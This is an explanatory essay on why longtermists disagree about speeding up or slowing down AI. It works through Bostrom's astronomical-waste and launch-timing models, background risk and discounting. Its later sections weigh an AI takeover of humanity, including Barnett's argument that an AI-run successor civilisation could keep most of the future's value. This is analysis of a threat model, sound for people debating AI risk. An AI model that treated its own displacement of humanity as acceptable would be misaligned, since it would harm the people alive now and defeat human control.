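# Why longtermists disagree about whether to speed up or slow down technological development

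## The shared framework and the two conclusions

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are among the most important moral features of what people do now. Some longtermists want technology, especially advanced artificial intelligence, to arrive sooner, and others want it to arrive later. They disagree even though both groups start from the same idea, that vastly more people may live after us than are alive today.

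The older of the two conclusions, reached by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is that safety matters more than speed. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) argued that astronomical waste, the value lost while the resources of space go unused before settlement, is enormous. He still concluded that utilitarians, who judge actions by the total well-being they produce, should maximise safety, meaning the probability that settlement happens at all. His reason was that galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people could realistically cause lasts years or decades.

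The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *The Risks of Stagnation*. He argues that humanity may be in a "time of perils", able to destroy itself but not yet careful enough to be safe, and that it would stay there if economic growth stopped. In his view, "it is stagnation that is risky", while growth leads to safety because richer societies spend more on protecting themselves.

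These two positions are less opposed than they look. Bostrom's rule puts safety before pace, but it does not imply that safety requires going slowly. If Aschenbrenner is right about the effects of growth, someone who follows Bostrom's rule should want growth. The camps disagree largely about whether faster development raises or lowers humanity's chance of survival. The Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry *Astronomical waste* argues that the case for haste fails on reflection because new technologies pose most of the existential risk. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) accepts that some technologies raise the risk but concludes that concern for long-term survival should typically favour speed.

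### What both sides take for granted

Both sides hold that people who do not yet exist count as much as people alive now. The philosopher Toby Ord, in an interview with Fitch about his book *The Precipice*, said that people still to come "don't count any less than we do". In practice, this means refusing to discount their well-being. Economists usually shrink future benefits by some percentage for every year of waiting. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord accepts doing this to money, because people could have invested it in the meantime and those who receive it later will probably be richer and need it less. He also accepts that humanity might not be around to enjoy a distant benefit, though he would rather model that danger openly than hide it in a discount rate. But he rejects caring less about well-being merely because it comes later. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year,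 a life saved five hundred years from now would count for less than a two-millionth of a life saved today, which is too little to support longtermism.

They also agree that the future could be very large. Humanity has lasted about 300,000 years, Ord notes, and a typical species lasts roughly a million. The Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years more, and descendants who reached other stars could last at least a thousand times longer than that. To compare the whole future with the present century he multiplies two ratios:

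value of the whole future ÷ value of this century ≈ (v̄ ÷ v₀) × (τ ÷ 100)

Here v₀ is the value humanity realises per year now, v̄ is the average value per year over the whole future, and τ is the number of years left. If life never got any better and humanity had only another million years, the future would still be worth ten thousand times the present century. Ord thinks either ratio could be a billion or more. The length of the future is enough for the longtermist's argument, so the argument doesn't depend on the far more disputed claim that a bigger civilisation is a better one.

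The remaining shared premise is that options should be compared by *expected value*: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results, and prefer the option with the higher total. In the example from the *Astronomical waste* entry, perhaps a billionth of all attainable value will be lost over the next decade because nobody is putting the universe's resources to good use. If the same decade carries a 0.1 percent chance of losing everything, the expected loss from that risk is a thousandth of the total, a million times the loss from waiting. Anyone who reasons this way will worry about the catastrophe first. But the calculation doesn't show whether a slower decade would have carried a higher or lower risk, and the two conclusions rest on different answers to that question.

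### Catastrophe, and for whom

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of the value its future could have had. Extinction is the clearest example. Ord gave Fitch two others: a collapse that leaves people as foragers forever in a ruined environment, and a "world in chains", where a global totalitarian regime confines everyone to extremely constrained lives. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a narrower definition, which counts only extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. Bostrom's 2003 definition concerns "Earth-originating intelligent life", which need not be human, so it leaves open whether a future of thriving machines and no people would be a catastrophe.

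How bad extinction is depends on whom one counts. On the impersonal view, creating good future lives counts in the same way as improving existing ones, so extinction is terrible mainly because of everyone who would never get to live. On the person-affecting view, what counts is how people fare who exist now or will exist whichever way one acts. Almost no future people meet that second condition because, as Bostrom pointed out in 2003, an action with large effects on the future also changes which sperm meets which egg, and therefore who is born. In practice, the view counts only people alive now.

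People alive today are ageing, and they will die whether or not humanity survives. Speed therefore matters to them in a way it does not matter to the total of all future lives. Bostrom noted in 2003 that a person-affecting utilitarian would have to weigh death from old age against death in a global catastrophe. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he asks what would be best for existing people, leaving the impersonal view for later work, and finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting for the sake of superintelligent AI. The Swedish mathematician Häggström reads the paper as an argument for AI accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. The 2003 and 2026 papers ask different moral questions, so the later one does not retract the earlier one. Someone who gives weight to both the impersonal and the person-affecting view,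 as many non-philosophers probably do, still has to decide how much weight each gets.

### Risk over time

The hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given survival so far. Adding it up over all time gives the cumulative risk, X, and the chance of never having a catastrophe is e^(−X).

If the hazard rate stays at 0.1 percent a year, the running total after a century is 0.1 and the chance of having survived is about 90 percent. The chance falls to 37 percent after a thousand years and about 1 in 22,000 after ten thousand. Over an unlimited future, the total is infinite and catastrophe is certain. If the rate instead starts at 0.1 percent and halves every century, the total never reaches 0.15, and humanity has roughly an 87 percent chance of never suffering a catastrophe. So anyone who hopes for a very long future has to hope that the hazard rate falls towards zero fast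 enough to keep the total finite. Both camps can accept this and still disagree about what makes the rate fall.

Risks also differ in how delay affects them. A patient with untreated heart disease runs a *state risk*, which accrues for as long as a dangerous condition lasts. Every month without treatment adds to the chance of a fatal heart attack. Bypass surgery carries a *transition risk*, which comes from making a change. The patient faces it once, whenever the operation happens, and postponing it helps only if something improves in the meantime, such as the surgeon's skill. Asteroids pose a state risk to humanity, since a collision by 2030 is more likely than one by 2029. The Forum's entry *State vs. step risk* ("step" is another word for "transition") gives AI as perhaps the clearest example of a step risk, and sees no general presumption for or against postponing such a step.

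Bostrom proposes the heart patient comparison in his 2026 paper to replace the more usual one with Russian roulette. It fits individuals better than humanity as a whole. Everyone alive is in the patient's position, because ageing will kill them. Humanity is not obviously ill in that way, and on the impersonal view the only counterpart to the disease is *background risk*, the existential risk from all other sources that continues while people hold a technology back.

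Which risks count as background depends on the technology in question. When considering a delay to AI, they include nuclear war and engineered pandemics. When considering a delay to synthetic biology, they include AI. The natural part of the background risk appears to be small. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate of less than one in 870,000 a year for natural extinction risk, so a large background risk would have to be mostly human-made.

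*Differential technological development* means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, instead of changing the pace of everything. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) traces the phrase to a paper Bostrom published in 2002. *Lock-in* occurs when values, institutions or power become fixed for so long that later generations cannot change them. The world in chains would be both a lock-in and an existential catastrophe, but lock-in need not be bad. Ord observes that if humanity's values are going to become fixed at some point, improving them beforehand could mean better guidance for millions of years.

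### Three meanings of "faster"

People who argue about pace often have different changes in mind, and a good argument about one of them can be worthless for another.

One change is to make all progress happen earlier, which Ord calls an *advancement*. The opposite is a delay. For example, a burst of extra progress in science, wealth, institutions and morals alike might put the world a year ahead of where it would have been, and it would then stay a year ahead. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) describes this as moving forward "the entire internal clock of civilisation". Ord suggests that a full year's advancement might take something like the effort of everyone now alive, working for a year, and that real opportunities are more likely to advance progress by days.

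A second change is to raise the growth rate permanently, which Ord calls a *speed-up*. If society achieves in 100 years what would have taken 101, it achieves in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010, and the lead keeps widening. Speed-ups may be rare. Even farming, which looks like a huge one, was probably an advancement. People invented it independently in at least five parts of the world, so whoever got there first probably only brought forward something that was coming anyway. In the simplest model that Trammell and Aschenbrenner use, a permanent acceleration can sometimes save a world otherwise certain to end in catastrophe, but a temporary one cannot. Their newer paper, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), concludes that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

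The third change is to speed up a single technology and leave the rest alone, which alters the order in which technologies arrive. AI might come before or after the methods for controlling it, and vaccines before or after the tools for designing pathogens. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say explicitly that their basic result covers only a perfectly balanced acceleration, not one that pulls some technologies forward without the others.

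Mixing these up produces bad arguments on both sides. Someone who defends rapid AI development by citing how much two centuries of growth raised life expectancy is using evidence about general progress to support a claim about one technology. Someone who opposes a two-year pause in AI by citing the dangers of stagnation is treating a short delay to one technology as a permanent halt to all of them. Nor do the dangers of AI show that the whole economy should grow more slowly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner deny that their paper is a case against regulating risky technologies; growth lowers risk in their model partly because it brings strict regulation sooner. Progress could also be better than permanent stasis, as Forethought's essay allows, even if shifting all of it a year earlier were harmful.

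### The questions in order

A *crux* is a belief that, if changed, would change a person's conclusion. Most of the likely cruxes fall under seven questions, and the answers to the earlier questions determine what the later ones are about.

1. What does delay cost, and who pays? On the impersonal view the bill is astronomical waste. On the person-affecting view it consists mostly of people who die before better medicine reaches them.
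2. What would count as a loss? If AI displaced humanity, the size of the loss would depend on whether the AI's future had value of its own.
3. How does pace change the total risk of catastrophe? Hurrying through a dangerous state shortens the exposure, whereas hurrying a dangerous transition may leave less time to prepare for it.
4. Can anyone change the order in which technologies arrive? If so, the overall pace may matter less than it seems to.
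5. What would slowing AI buy in practice? The hope is for time to make it safe. One worry is an *overhang*, unused computing power or methods that pile up during a pause and allow a sudden jump when it ends.
6. What would lock-in fix, and when? Delay might give people time to choose better values, or it might give a bad regime time to entrench itself.
7. How should one treat risk and uncertainty? Every comparison so far has relied on expected value, and a person who is unusually averse to the worst outcomes, or who distrusts very small probabilities of very large gains, may accept all the same estimates and still choose a different speed.

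## What a year of delay costs, and to whom

The largest estimate of the loss from delay comes from Bostrom's 2003 paper, which counts people who never exist. Bostrom estimated how many people a civilisation could support if it spread through the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. If settlement comes a century late, a century's worth of those lives is lost.

He used three round numbers. The supercluster holds about 10^13 stars. The energy of one star could run a computer performing about 10^42 operations a second, using technology that engineers had already outlined on paper. A human brain performs perhaps 10^17 operations a second, or fewer. Dividing the computing power of all the stars by the needs of one brain gives the number of simulated people who could be alive at once:

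10^13 × 10^42 ÷ 10^17 = 10^38

If a life lasts about a century, a century of delay means 10^38 fewer lives. A century has about three billion seconds, so each second of delay means roughly 10^29 fewer lives.

For readers who doubt that a simulation could be a person, Bostrom gave a second estimate that counts only biological people. If an average star could support ten billion of them, the supercluster would hold 10^23 at a time, and each second of delay would mean the loss of more than ten trillion (10^13) lives. He also mentioned a far higher figure, 10^46 lives a century, but thought it a poor lower bound because reaching it would require a civilisation to make productive use of everything the universe now loses to entropy.

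On any of these estimates, hurrying looks like the best thing anyone could do, because bringing settlement forward by one second would create far more people than have ever lived.

### How the case for speed reverses

The lives lost with each second of delay have to be weighed against the risk of a catastrophe, which would lose all of the same civilisation's future lives. If the supercluster stays usable for a billion years, a cautious assumption, it could support 10^38 lives in each of ten million centuries, or 10^45 in total. One percentage point of existential risk therefore amounts to an expected loss of 10^43 lives. Delay loses 10^38 lives a century, so it would take 100,000 centuries, or ten million years, to lose as many. Bostrom estimates that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of "over 10 million years".

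This result depends only on the share of the future that a year of delay uses up, which is one billionth in this example. Replacing the 10^38 with the biological estimate gives the same ten million years, because the losses from delay and from catastrophe shrink by the same factor. The Effective Altruism Forum's example, a billionth of all attainable value per decade, implies a share one-tenth as large, so a percentage point would be worth a hundred million years of delay.

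On the impersonal view, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than about one in a billion. Astronomical waste is therefore almost never the main loss from waiting. If other dangers carry a 0.1 percent chance of ending humanity each year, a year of waiting loses a thousandth of the future's expected value to those dangers and a billionth to waste. A longtermist who wants speed for impersonal reasons needs an argument based on background risk rather than on the 10^29 potential lives lost with each second of delay.

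### The assumptions that carry the result

Bostrom assumed that the future lives would be worth living. He thought this a modest assumption, since most people think that lives today usually are, and a civilisation able to settle a supercluster could presumably ensure that its people's lives were too. His argument also assumes that value does not shrink with time and that it grows with scale, and these two assumptions deserve more attention.

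Bostrom is right that the waste would still be enormous if future goods were discounted somewhat. But the amount of delay that a reduction in risk justifies is much more sensitive to discounting. If future well-being loses 3 percent of its weight with every year of waiting, a year's delay loses 3 percent of the future's value, and reducing risk by one percentage point justifies about four months of delay, instead of the ten million years it justifies without discounting. Even a discount rate of 0.01 percent a year reduces that to a century. The priority of safety over speed therefore depends on rejecting this kind of discounting almost completely, as most longtermists do, for the reasons Ord gives.

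Bostrom's argument assumes that a good life counts for no less when many other people also have good lives. He points out that this view needn't be utilitarian, since it could value friendship, character, self-expression or beauty, as long as more of these is better. But if a civilisation of ten billion people on one planet is already about as good as a civilisation can be, leaving the galaxies empty wastes little or nothing. Extinction would still be a disaster, because it would cut short a history that could have run for a very long time. So people who reject Bostrom's assumption about scale lose the impersonal case for haste but keep most of the case for caution.

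### What people alive now stand to lose

On the person-affecting view, the trillions of people not yet born don't count. In 2003, Bostrom thought the answer under this view depended on whether anyone then living could survive to enjoy a spacefaring civilisation. If not, sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the world's six billion people. He considered that loss broadly comparable to poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing extinction would be very important but would not outweigh everything else.

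Delay could matter much more to existing people if they might survive long enough to benefit from the technology. Bostrom thought it overconfident to put the chance of this below about 1 percent, given how badly people forecast technology. A 1 percent chance of living for perhaps billions of subjective years could be worth more than the rest of an ordinary life, provided extra years and abilities keep their value. Extra money seems to lose its value quickly (Bill Gates is not obviously much happier than people with far less), but longer life and greater mental powers may not. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of part of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, also says that the person-affecting perspective favours speed because existing people can benefit only if the technology comes before they die.

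Bostrom's 2026 paper adds a set of calculations. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, might cure the diseases that kill most of them and reverse ageing, but it might also kill everyone.

His simplest model offers only two options, launching superintelligence now or never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left (a global life expectancy of 73, less a median age of a little over 30, rounded). With it, he supposes that everyone would face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

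(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97 percent.

The 97 percent figure has drawn a lot of attention, and it depends heavily on the assumed life expectancy of 1,400 years. If the technology didn't affect ageing and raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the threshold would drop to 33 percent. If those 60 years were also twice as good as present ones, it would be 67 percent. More importantly, the 97 percent figure compares launching now with never launching, and few people who want to slow AI down want to wait forever. The acceptable risk is far lower when waiting is an option.

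### How long existing people should wait

The second model in Bostrom's paper lets people choose the launch date. Safety research makes a launch less dangerous each year, and meanwhile people go on dying. Launching at time t gives the average person an expected remaining life of

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0 t)) ÷ m0 + e^(−m0 t) × (1 − p0 e^(−rt)) ÷ m1

The part before the plus sign is the time a person can expect to live before the launch. The rest is the chance of living to see the launch, times the chance that the launch goes well, times the long life that follows. Setting the slope of E(t) to zero gives the best time to launch:

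t* = (1/r) ln[p0(m0 + r) ÷ (m0 − m1)]

The symbols mean the following.

- t* is the best delay, in years.
- p0 is the probability that a launch today would kill everyone.
- r is the rate at which safety work reduces that probability. If the risk falls by a fraction g each year, then r = −ln(1 − g), so a fall of 10 percent a year gives r ≈ 0.105.
- m0 is the yearly death rate before launch, 1/40 or 2.5 percent.
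- m1 is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or about 0.07 percent.
- ln is the natural logarithm. If the quantity in the square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero.

These are some of the delays that Bostrom reports:

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk today 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now | never |
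| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

The longest delays are justified when the starting risk is high and safety work reduces it slowly but meaningfully. If safety work progresses very quickly, a short delay is enough, and if it achieves very little, waiting leads to more deaths while barely reducing the risk.

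The formula implies that people should wait until the risk has fallen to (m0 − m1) ÷ (m0 + r) and then launch. If the risk falls 10 percent a year, that threshold is 18.6 percent. The same assumptions would justify accepting a 97 percent risk if the only alternative were never launching.

The model makes the best delay look too short because it gives everyone the same constant 2.5 percent chance of dying each year. The actual death rate is about 0.8 percent, or 62 million deaths a year among some eight billion people. The average person does have about 40 years left, but most deaths will come towards the end of that time, so fewer people would die during the next few years of delay than the model implies. With a starting risk of 20 percent that falls by a tenth each year, using 0.8 percent lengthens the best delay from eight months to about eleven years. Eleven years is somewhat too long,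 because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, so the best delay on these assumptions is between the two figures, probably closer to eleven years.

### Discounting, quality of life and the worse off

Bostrom also asks what happens if people care less about benefits simply because they come later. Most of the benefits are centuries away, while the danger of a failed launch is immediate, so discounting favours waiting. With a 20 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year, a 3 percent discount rate raises the best delay from 8 months to 2.6 years. The effect is much larger when safety work is slow. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by only 1 percent a year, discounting changes the best choice from launching at once to waiting 29 years.

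Better lives after the launch, by contrast, favor launching sooner. If each year of life would be twice as good as a year now, still with 3 percent discounting, launching at once is again best when the risk is 20 percent. For a 50 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year, the best delay drops from 11.3 years to 6.7. Making life ten times as good shortens it only to 4.1 years. Beyond a certain point, further improvements in life after the launch change the best delay little, because people must survive the launch to benefit. Even an infinitely good future would justify an immediate launch in this case only if the risk were below about 34 percent.

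A higher discount rate lengthens the best delay if later life is only longer, but can shorten it if later life is also much better, because impatient people want the better life to start soon. For example, if the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, and life afterwards is twice as good, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 percent shortens the best delay from 7.7 years to 5.7. Anyone who uses discounting to argue for caution on behalf of existing people should therefore say how good they expect life to be after a successful launch.

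None of these averages fits everyone. A healthy 25-year-old can wait decades for a safer launch, while an 85-year-old probably can't. People who are poor, ill or miserable also have less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds. Bostrom argues that *prioritarians*, who give extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off, should therefore want an earlier date than the averages suggest. Poor countries have younger populations, which he considers as a possible reason for them to wait longer, but their people still seem to have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

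The argument depends on who counts as badly off. If it is people with little time left, the old deserve extra weight, which favours speed. But the young deserve it if being badly off means having lived few years, and that favours delay. Bostrom rejects the second view with an example. A child of 10 and an adult of 20 will both die at 30 unless they get a drug that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. It seems odd to say that the child has the stronger claim merely because she has lived fewer years.

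Bostrom also discusses what he calls the "full cup" view, that a life is complete at about 70 and gains little from further years. On this view the best delay would be significantly longer, because much of the benefit of success would disappear and a failed launch would mostly harm the young, who have not had their 70 years. He suspects that people find the view attractive because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which the technology is supposed to remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is decent evidence that old people want to go on living, but weaker evidence on whether anyone would value a ninth century of life as much as a first.

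Existing people would also lose less from a delay if ageing could be slowed without superintelligence. Suppose it became clear that ageing would slow by 90 percent within five years. Bostrom calculates that existing people would then lose less from a 50-year wait than they would now from a 10-year wait. He told commenters that longevity research, or progress in cryonics (preserving bodies at low temperature in the hope of later revival), would be a good way to increase how long it is best to wait. So the person-affecting case for hurrying AI depends partly on other medical progress remaining slow.

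### The same calculation for humanity

Bostrom's 2026 paper has no impersonal version of this model. The closest thing to one is Binder's minimalist 2021 model, which Bostrom cites in a footnote. Binder's model weighs the background risk that builds up during a delay against the one-time risk of the launch, and the version below follows the same idea.

Let h be the yearly background risk. Suppose that a successful launch removes this risk for good, that a failed launch loses everything, and that whatever happens before the launch is too small to matter beside the future. Humanity then does best by maximising its chance of getting through both dangers:

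S(t) = e^(−ht) × (1 − p0 e^(−rt))

The first factor is the chance of surviving until the launch and the second is the chance that the launch goes well. The slope of S(t) is zero when

p0(h + r) e^(−rt) = h

and solving for t gives

t* = (1/r) ln[p0(h + r) ÷ h]

Under this formula, humanity should wait as long as safety work increases the chance of a successful launch by a larger proportion than the background risk, and should launch when the two are equal. If m1 is set to zero, the formula is the same as the one for existing people, except that h replaces m0. People alive now face a "background risk" of 2.5 percent a year because they are mortal, while humanity's may be far smaller.

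In an illustrative case, the launch risk is 20 percent today and falls by 10 percent a year. The best delay for existing people is then about 8 months, using Bostrom's constant death rate. For humanity, it is about 29 years if the background risk is 0.1 percent a year. It would be about 160 years if there were no background risk and waiting lost only a billionth of the future each year.

Here is what several delays would mean on both accounts, keeping the background risk at 0.1 percent a year:

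| Delay | Risk at launch | Chance that humanity survives | Expected further life of people alive now |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 80% | 1,120 years |
| 8 months | 18.6% | 81% | 1,121 years |
| 11 years | 6.3% | 93% | 1,006 years |
| 29 years | 0.9% | 96% | 692 years |
| 160 years | almost zero | 85% | 65 years |

The 160-year delay is bad even for humanity in this case, because the background risk over that time adds up to a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. The delay would be right only if the world were otherwise almost perfectly safe.

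Existing people's life expectancy changes little over a wide range of launch dates. Waiting 8 months instead of launching at once adds less than a year to it, and waiting 11 years reduces it by about a tenth. The 11-year wait also raises humanity's chance of survival from 81 to 93 percent. A commenter on Bostrom's paper proposed asking how far the best launch date moves if people will give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for future generations. In this example, it moves from 8 months to almost 11 years. A mostly person-affecting view with a modest concern for future generations can therefore favor a much later launch than a purely person-affecting one.

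The gap between the two views depends on the estimates. If the background risk were 1 percent a year, the best delay for humanity would be 8 years. At 0.01 percent, it would be 51 years. Above about 2.6 percent, humanity too should launch immediately. The starting launch risk matters just as much. If it is 1 percent and the background risk is 0.1 percent a year, humanity should wait only 7 months, and existing people should not wait at all. At these rates of progress and death, the views disagree about whether to wait when the launch risk starts between roughly 1 and 19 percent.

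The weakest assumption is that safety work will keep cutting the risk by a tenth every year for decades. If it did so for ten years and then stalled, the best delay for humanity would be ten years, since waiting longer would only add background risk. In Bostrom's more elaborate model, safety progress comes in a burst once the finished system exists, which favours a short pause then over a long one beforehand. The formula also assumes that one decision-maker chooses the launch date for everyone's benefit. A government that feared a 1 percent yearly chance of its own destruction, and used that figure instead of humanity's 0.1 percent, would launch when the risk was still almost 9 percent, even though humanity as a whole would do better to wait until it fell below 1 percent.

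### Objections to the calculation for existing people

Häggström objects that the 2026 paper counts only living people, even though Bostrom's earlier work did much to make longtermists care about future people. He also objects that it measures the well-being of the living but mostly leaves out what they want. He says ordinary people would not accept even a 1 percent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for the chance to live to 1,000, and would think the question mad. He adds that some versions of the model favour an immediate launch even at a 95 percent risk. That is correct, though in the basic timing model it happens only when safety work makes no progress at all. If the risk fell by just 0.1 percent a year, the best delay would be 17 years.

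He also finds it shocking that the paper never mentions consent, and thinks nobody should take such a step unless a solid majority of the world's population agrees. Consent concerns who may decide, so it doesn't change how much people lose from delay, but the objection about preferences does. Someone who would happily die at 85 in a world that carries on loses less from delay than the model assumes, and more from extinction.

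Jan Kulveit made a similar point in the discussion below the online version of Bostrom's paper. He argued that existing people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that a patient's wishes ought to count in a decision about surgery. Bostrom answered that the patient presumably makes the final decision, but someone can still work out the trade-offs to inform it. On families, he thinks that the old caring about their grandchildren and the young caring about their grandparents roughly cancel out. But he agreed that a wish for the world not to end would need the impersonal analysis, which he had "(lamely) set aside". He explained in a note at the top that he had planned to include this analysis but dropped it because the paper was already too long. He said it might never get written.

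Another commenter asked what would have happened if earlier generations had reasoned this way. They were also going to die, and could have staked everything on a slim hope of immortality. If they had, humanity would probably have gone extinct long ago. This seems to be a serious objection to guiding society by the person-affecting view alone, but a weaker one to treating the view as one consideration among several, as Bostrom does. He says he would not endorse the view all things considered, but thinks it could have seats in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly where each plausible moral theory has some votes. Häggström calls the paper's statement of its limits a "deniability clause" and holds Bostrom responsible for which half of the analysis he chose to publish first.

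People in the same discussion also disagreed about what the public wants. One side pointed to climate policy and nuclear waste rules, which look decades or centuries ahead. Bostrom replied that governments spend far less on such things than on amenities for people alive now, and leave debts to later generations. Another participant cited survey research by Schubert and colleagues in which people, when asked in the simplest terms, did not find human extinction uniquely bad. This gives some support to the idea that ordinary morality favours people alive now. But the model assumes indifference to extinction apart from the harm to those already alive, and the research doesn't show that people are that indifferent.

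In a footnote, Bostrom writes that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. The sharpest objection, from a commenter, is that a plan certain to kill 97 percent of people so that the remaining 3 percent could live 1,400 years would then score exactly as well as a gamble with a 97 percent chance of killing everyone. Nearly everybody would find the plan monstrous. Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the gamble is worse, because the plan would leave survivors who could have children.

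Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only that life expectancy goes up, not that a 97 percent risk is acceptable, and that it ignores fairness and other considerations that would bear on any real decision. He added that killing people chosen by lottery may differ morally from letting technology go ahead, even if the numbers match, and that the lottery would leave survivors and victims with very unequal lives. These are reasonable answers about the 97 percent, but part of the objection also applies to the timing model, which adds up expected years of life in the same way. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, that model puts the best launch date about nine years from now, when the risk would be 32 percent. Anyone who accepts this launch date but would refuse to kill a third of humanity to give everyone else very long lives has to explain why a one-in-three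 chance of killing all of humanity is better. The moral difference between killing people and allowing them to die may be the explanation, but the calculation doesn't include it.

Another objection in the discussion was that death is the worst outcome in the model. One commenter raised the neglected possibility that powerful people would align the AI to themselves and keep everyone else in permanent servitude, and thought this a typical result of narrowly failing to make AI safe for all. If that danger is real, the model omits the worst possible outcome, and even someone who cared only about people now alive should be willing to wait longer for the danger to shrink.

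### Counting on one view at a time

In the example above, cutting the launch risk from 20 to 19 percent is worth about six months of delay to existing people. The same cut is worth about 12 years of delay to humanity if background risk is 0.1 percent a year, and over ten million years if astronomical waste is the only loss from delay.

The usual mistake is to take the benefits from one of these accounts and the risks from the other. Someone arguing for speeding up might list the 62 million people who die each year, add the galaxies that a successful civilisation could fill, and then count extinction as only eight billion deaths. But the galaxies count only on the impersonal view, and on that view extinction would mean losing them too. The person should include the galaxies in both the benefits and the risks, or leave them out entirely.

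People arguing for delay can make the same mistake in reverse. They may warn everyone now alive that AI could kill them, then say that a fifty-year delay hardly matters because fifty years is such a tiny part of humanity's future. It is, but most of the people they are warning would die before the delay ended.

On the impersonal view, each of those deaths matters in full, but 62 million lives, even very long ones, are a negligible fraction of 10^45. On the person-affecting view, those deaths are nearly all of the harm done by delay. Someone who finds both views partly convincing has to do each calculation separately and then decide how many years of their own generation's expected life they would give up to make humanity's survival more likely. In the illustration, the first 11 years of delay raise the chance of survival by 13 percentage points and reduce that expected life by about a tenth.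 The next 18 years raise the chance by another 3 or 4 points and reduce expected life by almost three times as much.

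## Whether a future run by AI would still have value

The calculations above treat a failed launch of superintelligence as the loss of humanity's entire future. On the impersonal view, how much is lost depends on what happens afterwards. An asteroid that sterilised the Earth would leave nobody to settle the galaxies, but AI systems that destroyed or overpowered humanity might go on to settle them.

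Utilitarians who agree completely about ethics can disagree about how much value would be lost if AI ran the future. Utilitarianism counts well-being wherever it occurs, so it implies that a universe full of happy machines would be good. But utilitarians can't work out from their theory whether the machines would be happy, feel anything at all, or want to create other minds that feel.

### The replacement argument

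Matthew Barnett, who co-founded an AI start-up, argued in 2025 that the usual longtermist case for delaying AI overlooks the potential value of a civilisation run by AI. He restated the argument in January 2026 in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*. Bostrom's case for putting safety before speed, he says, concerned disasters that would end all intelligent life from Earth. An AI takeover would be a catastrophe too, but the AI systems that replaced humanity could build a civilisation that spreads just as far. Barnett argues that an impartial utilitarian has no reason to prefer human minds to equally happy artificial ones. The loss would therefore fall mainly on the eight billion people now alive, for whom he agrees it would be an absolute disaster. If the main lives at stake are theirs, the danger to them has to be weighed against the lives AI could save by speeding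 up medicine. He adds that an AI powerful enough to wipe out humanity would also be powerful enough to cure ageing.

Barnett would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point. A simple count of lives supports both choices. Cutting the risk to eight billion people by ten points prevents 800 million expected deaths, while 62 million people die during a one-year delay. Cutting it by one point prevents 80 million expected deaths, while about 620 million people die during a ten-year delay. A delay breaks even if it cuts the risk by roughly 0.8 percentage points per year.

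That count assumes that AI would prevent all those deaths from the day it arrived. Charlie Guthmann, replying to Barnett, thought this far too generous, since drug approval alone takes years. He also complained that Barnett treats the long-run harms as unknowable and the medical benefits as assured. Toby Tremlett, who also replied, pointed out that the argument doesn't cover every way AI could end humanity. If someone used AI to design a pathogen that killed everyone before machines could maintain their own power plants, there would be no successor civilisation.

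Barnett also holds that technologies become safe mainly through use, that the effects of a delay would probably fade over time, and that nobody can predict the far future. The claim about replacement can be judged separately from these views.

### What the answer does to the numbers

Let w be the value of the future after an AI takeover, as a share of the value it would have had without one. If the probability of a takeover is p, the expected loss is

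p × (1 − w)

The usual longtermist calculation sets w to 0, while Barnett's argument depends on w being close to 1. The table shows the difference this makes when the risk of takeover is 10 percent.

| w | Expected loss of future value | Delay worth accepting to remove the risk, if waste is the only loss from waiting | Best delay if background risk is 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 100 million years | 22 years |
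| 0.5 | 5% | 50 million years | 16 years |
| 0.9 | 1% | 10 million years | 7 months |

The third column uses the earlier assumption that a year of delay wastes a billionth of the future. The last column uses the earlier formula for humanity's best launch date, with p0(1 − w) in place of p0. It assumes that safety work reduces the takeover risk by a tenth each year and that a background catastrophe would leave no civilisation of any kind.

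When astronomical waste is the only loss from waiting, the case for caution is overwhelming even if w, the value of an AI-run future relative to a human-run one, is 0.9. A year's delay that cuts the takeover risk by one percentage point would be a mistake only if w were above 0.9999999. David Denkenberger made this objection to Barnett, arguing that the stakes stop being astronomical only if the two futures are almost exactly equal in value, which he thought extremely unlikely. Barnett answered that preventing a takeover may only postpone the loss of human control. That answer concerns how long the effects last and doesn't change w.

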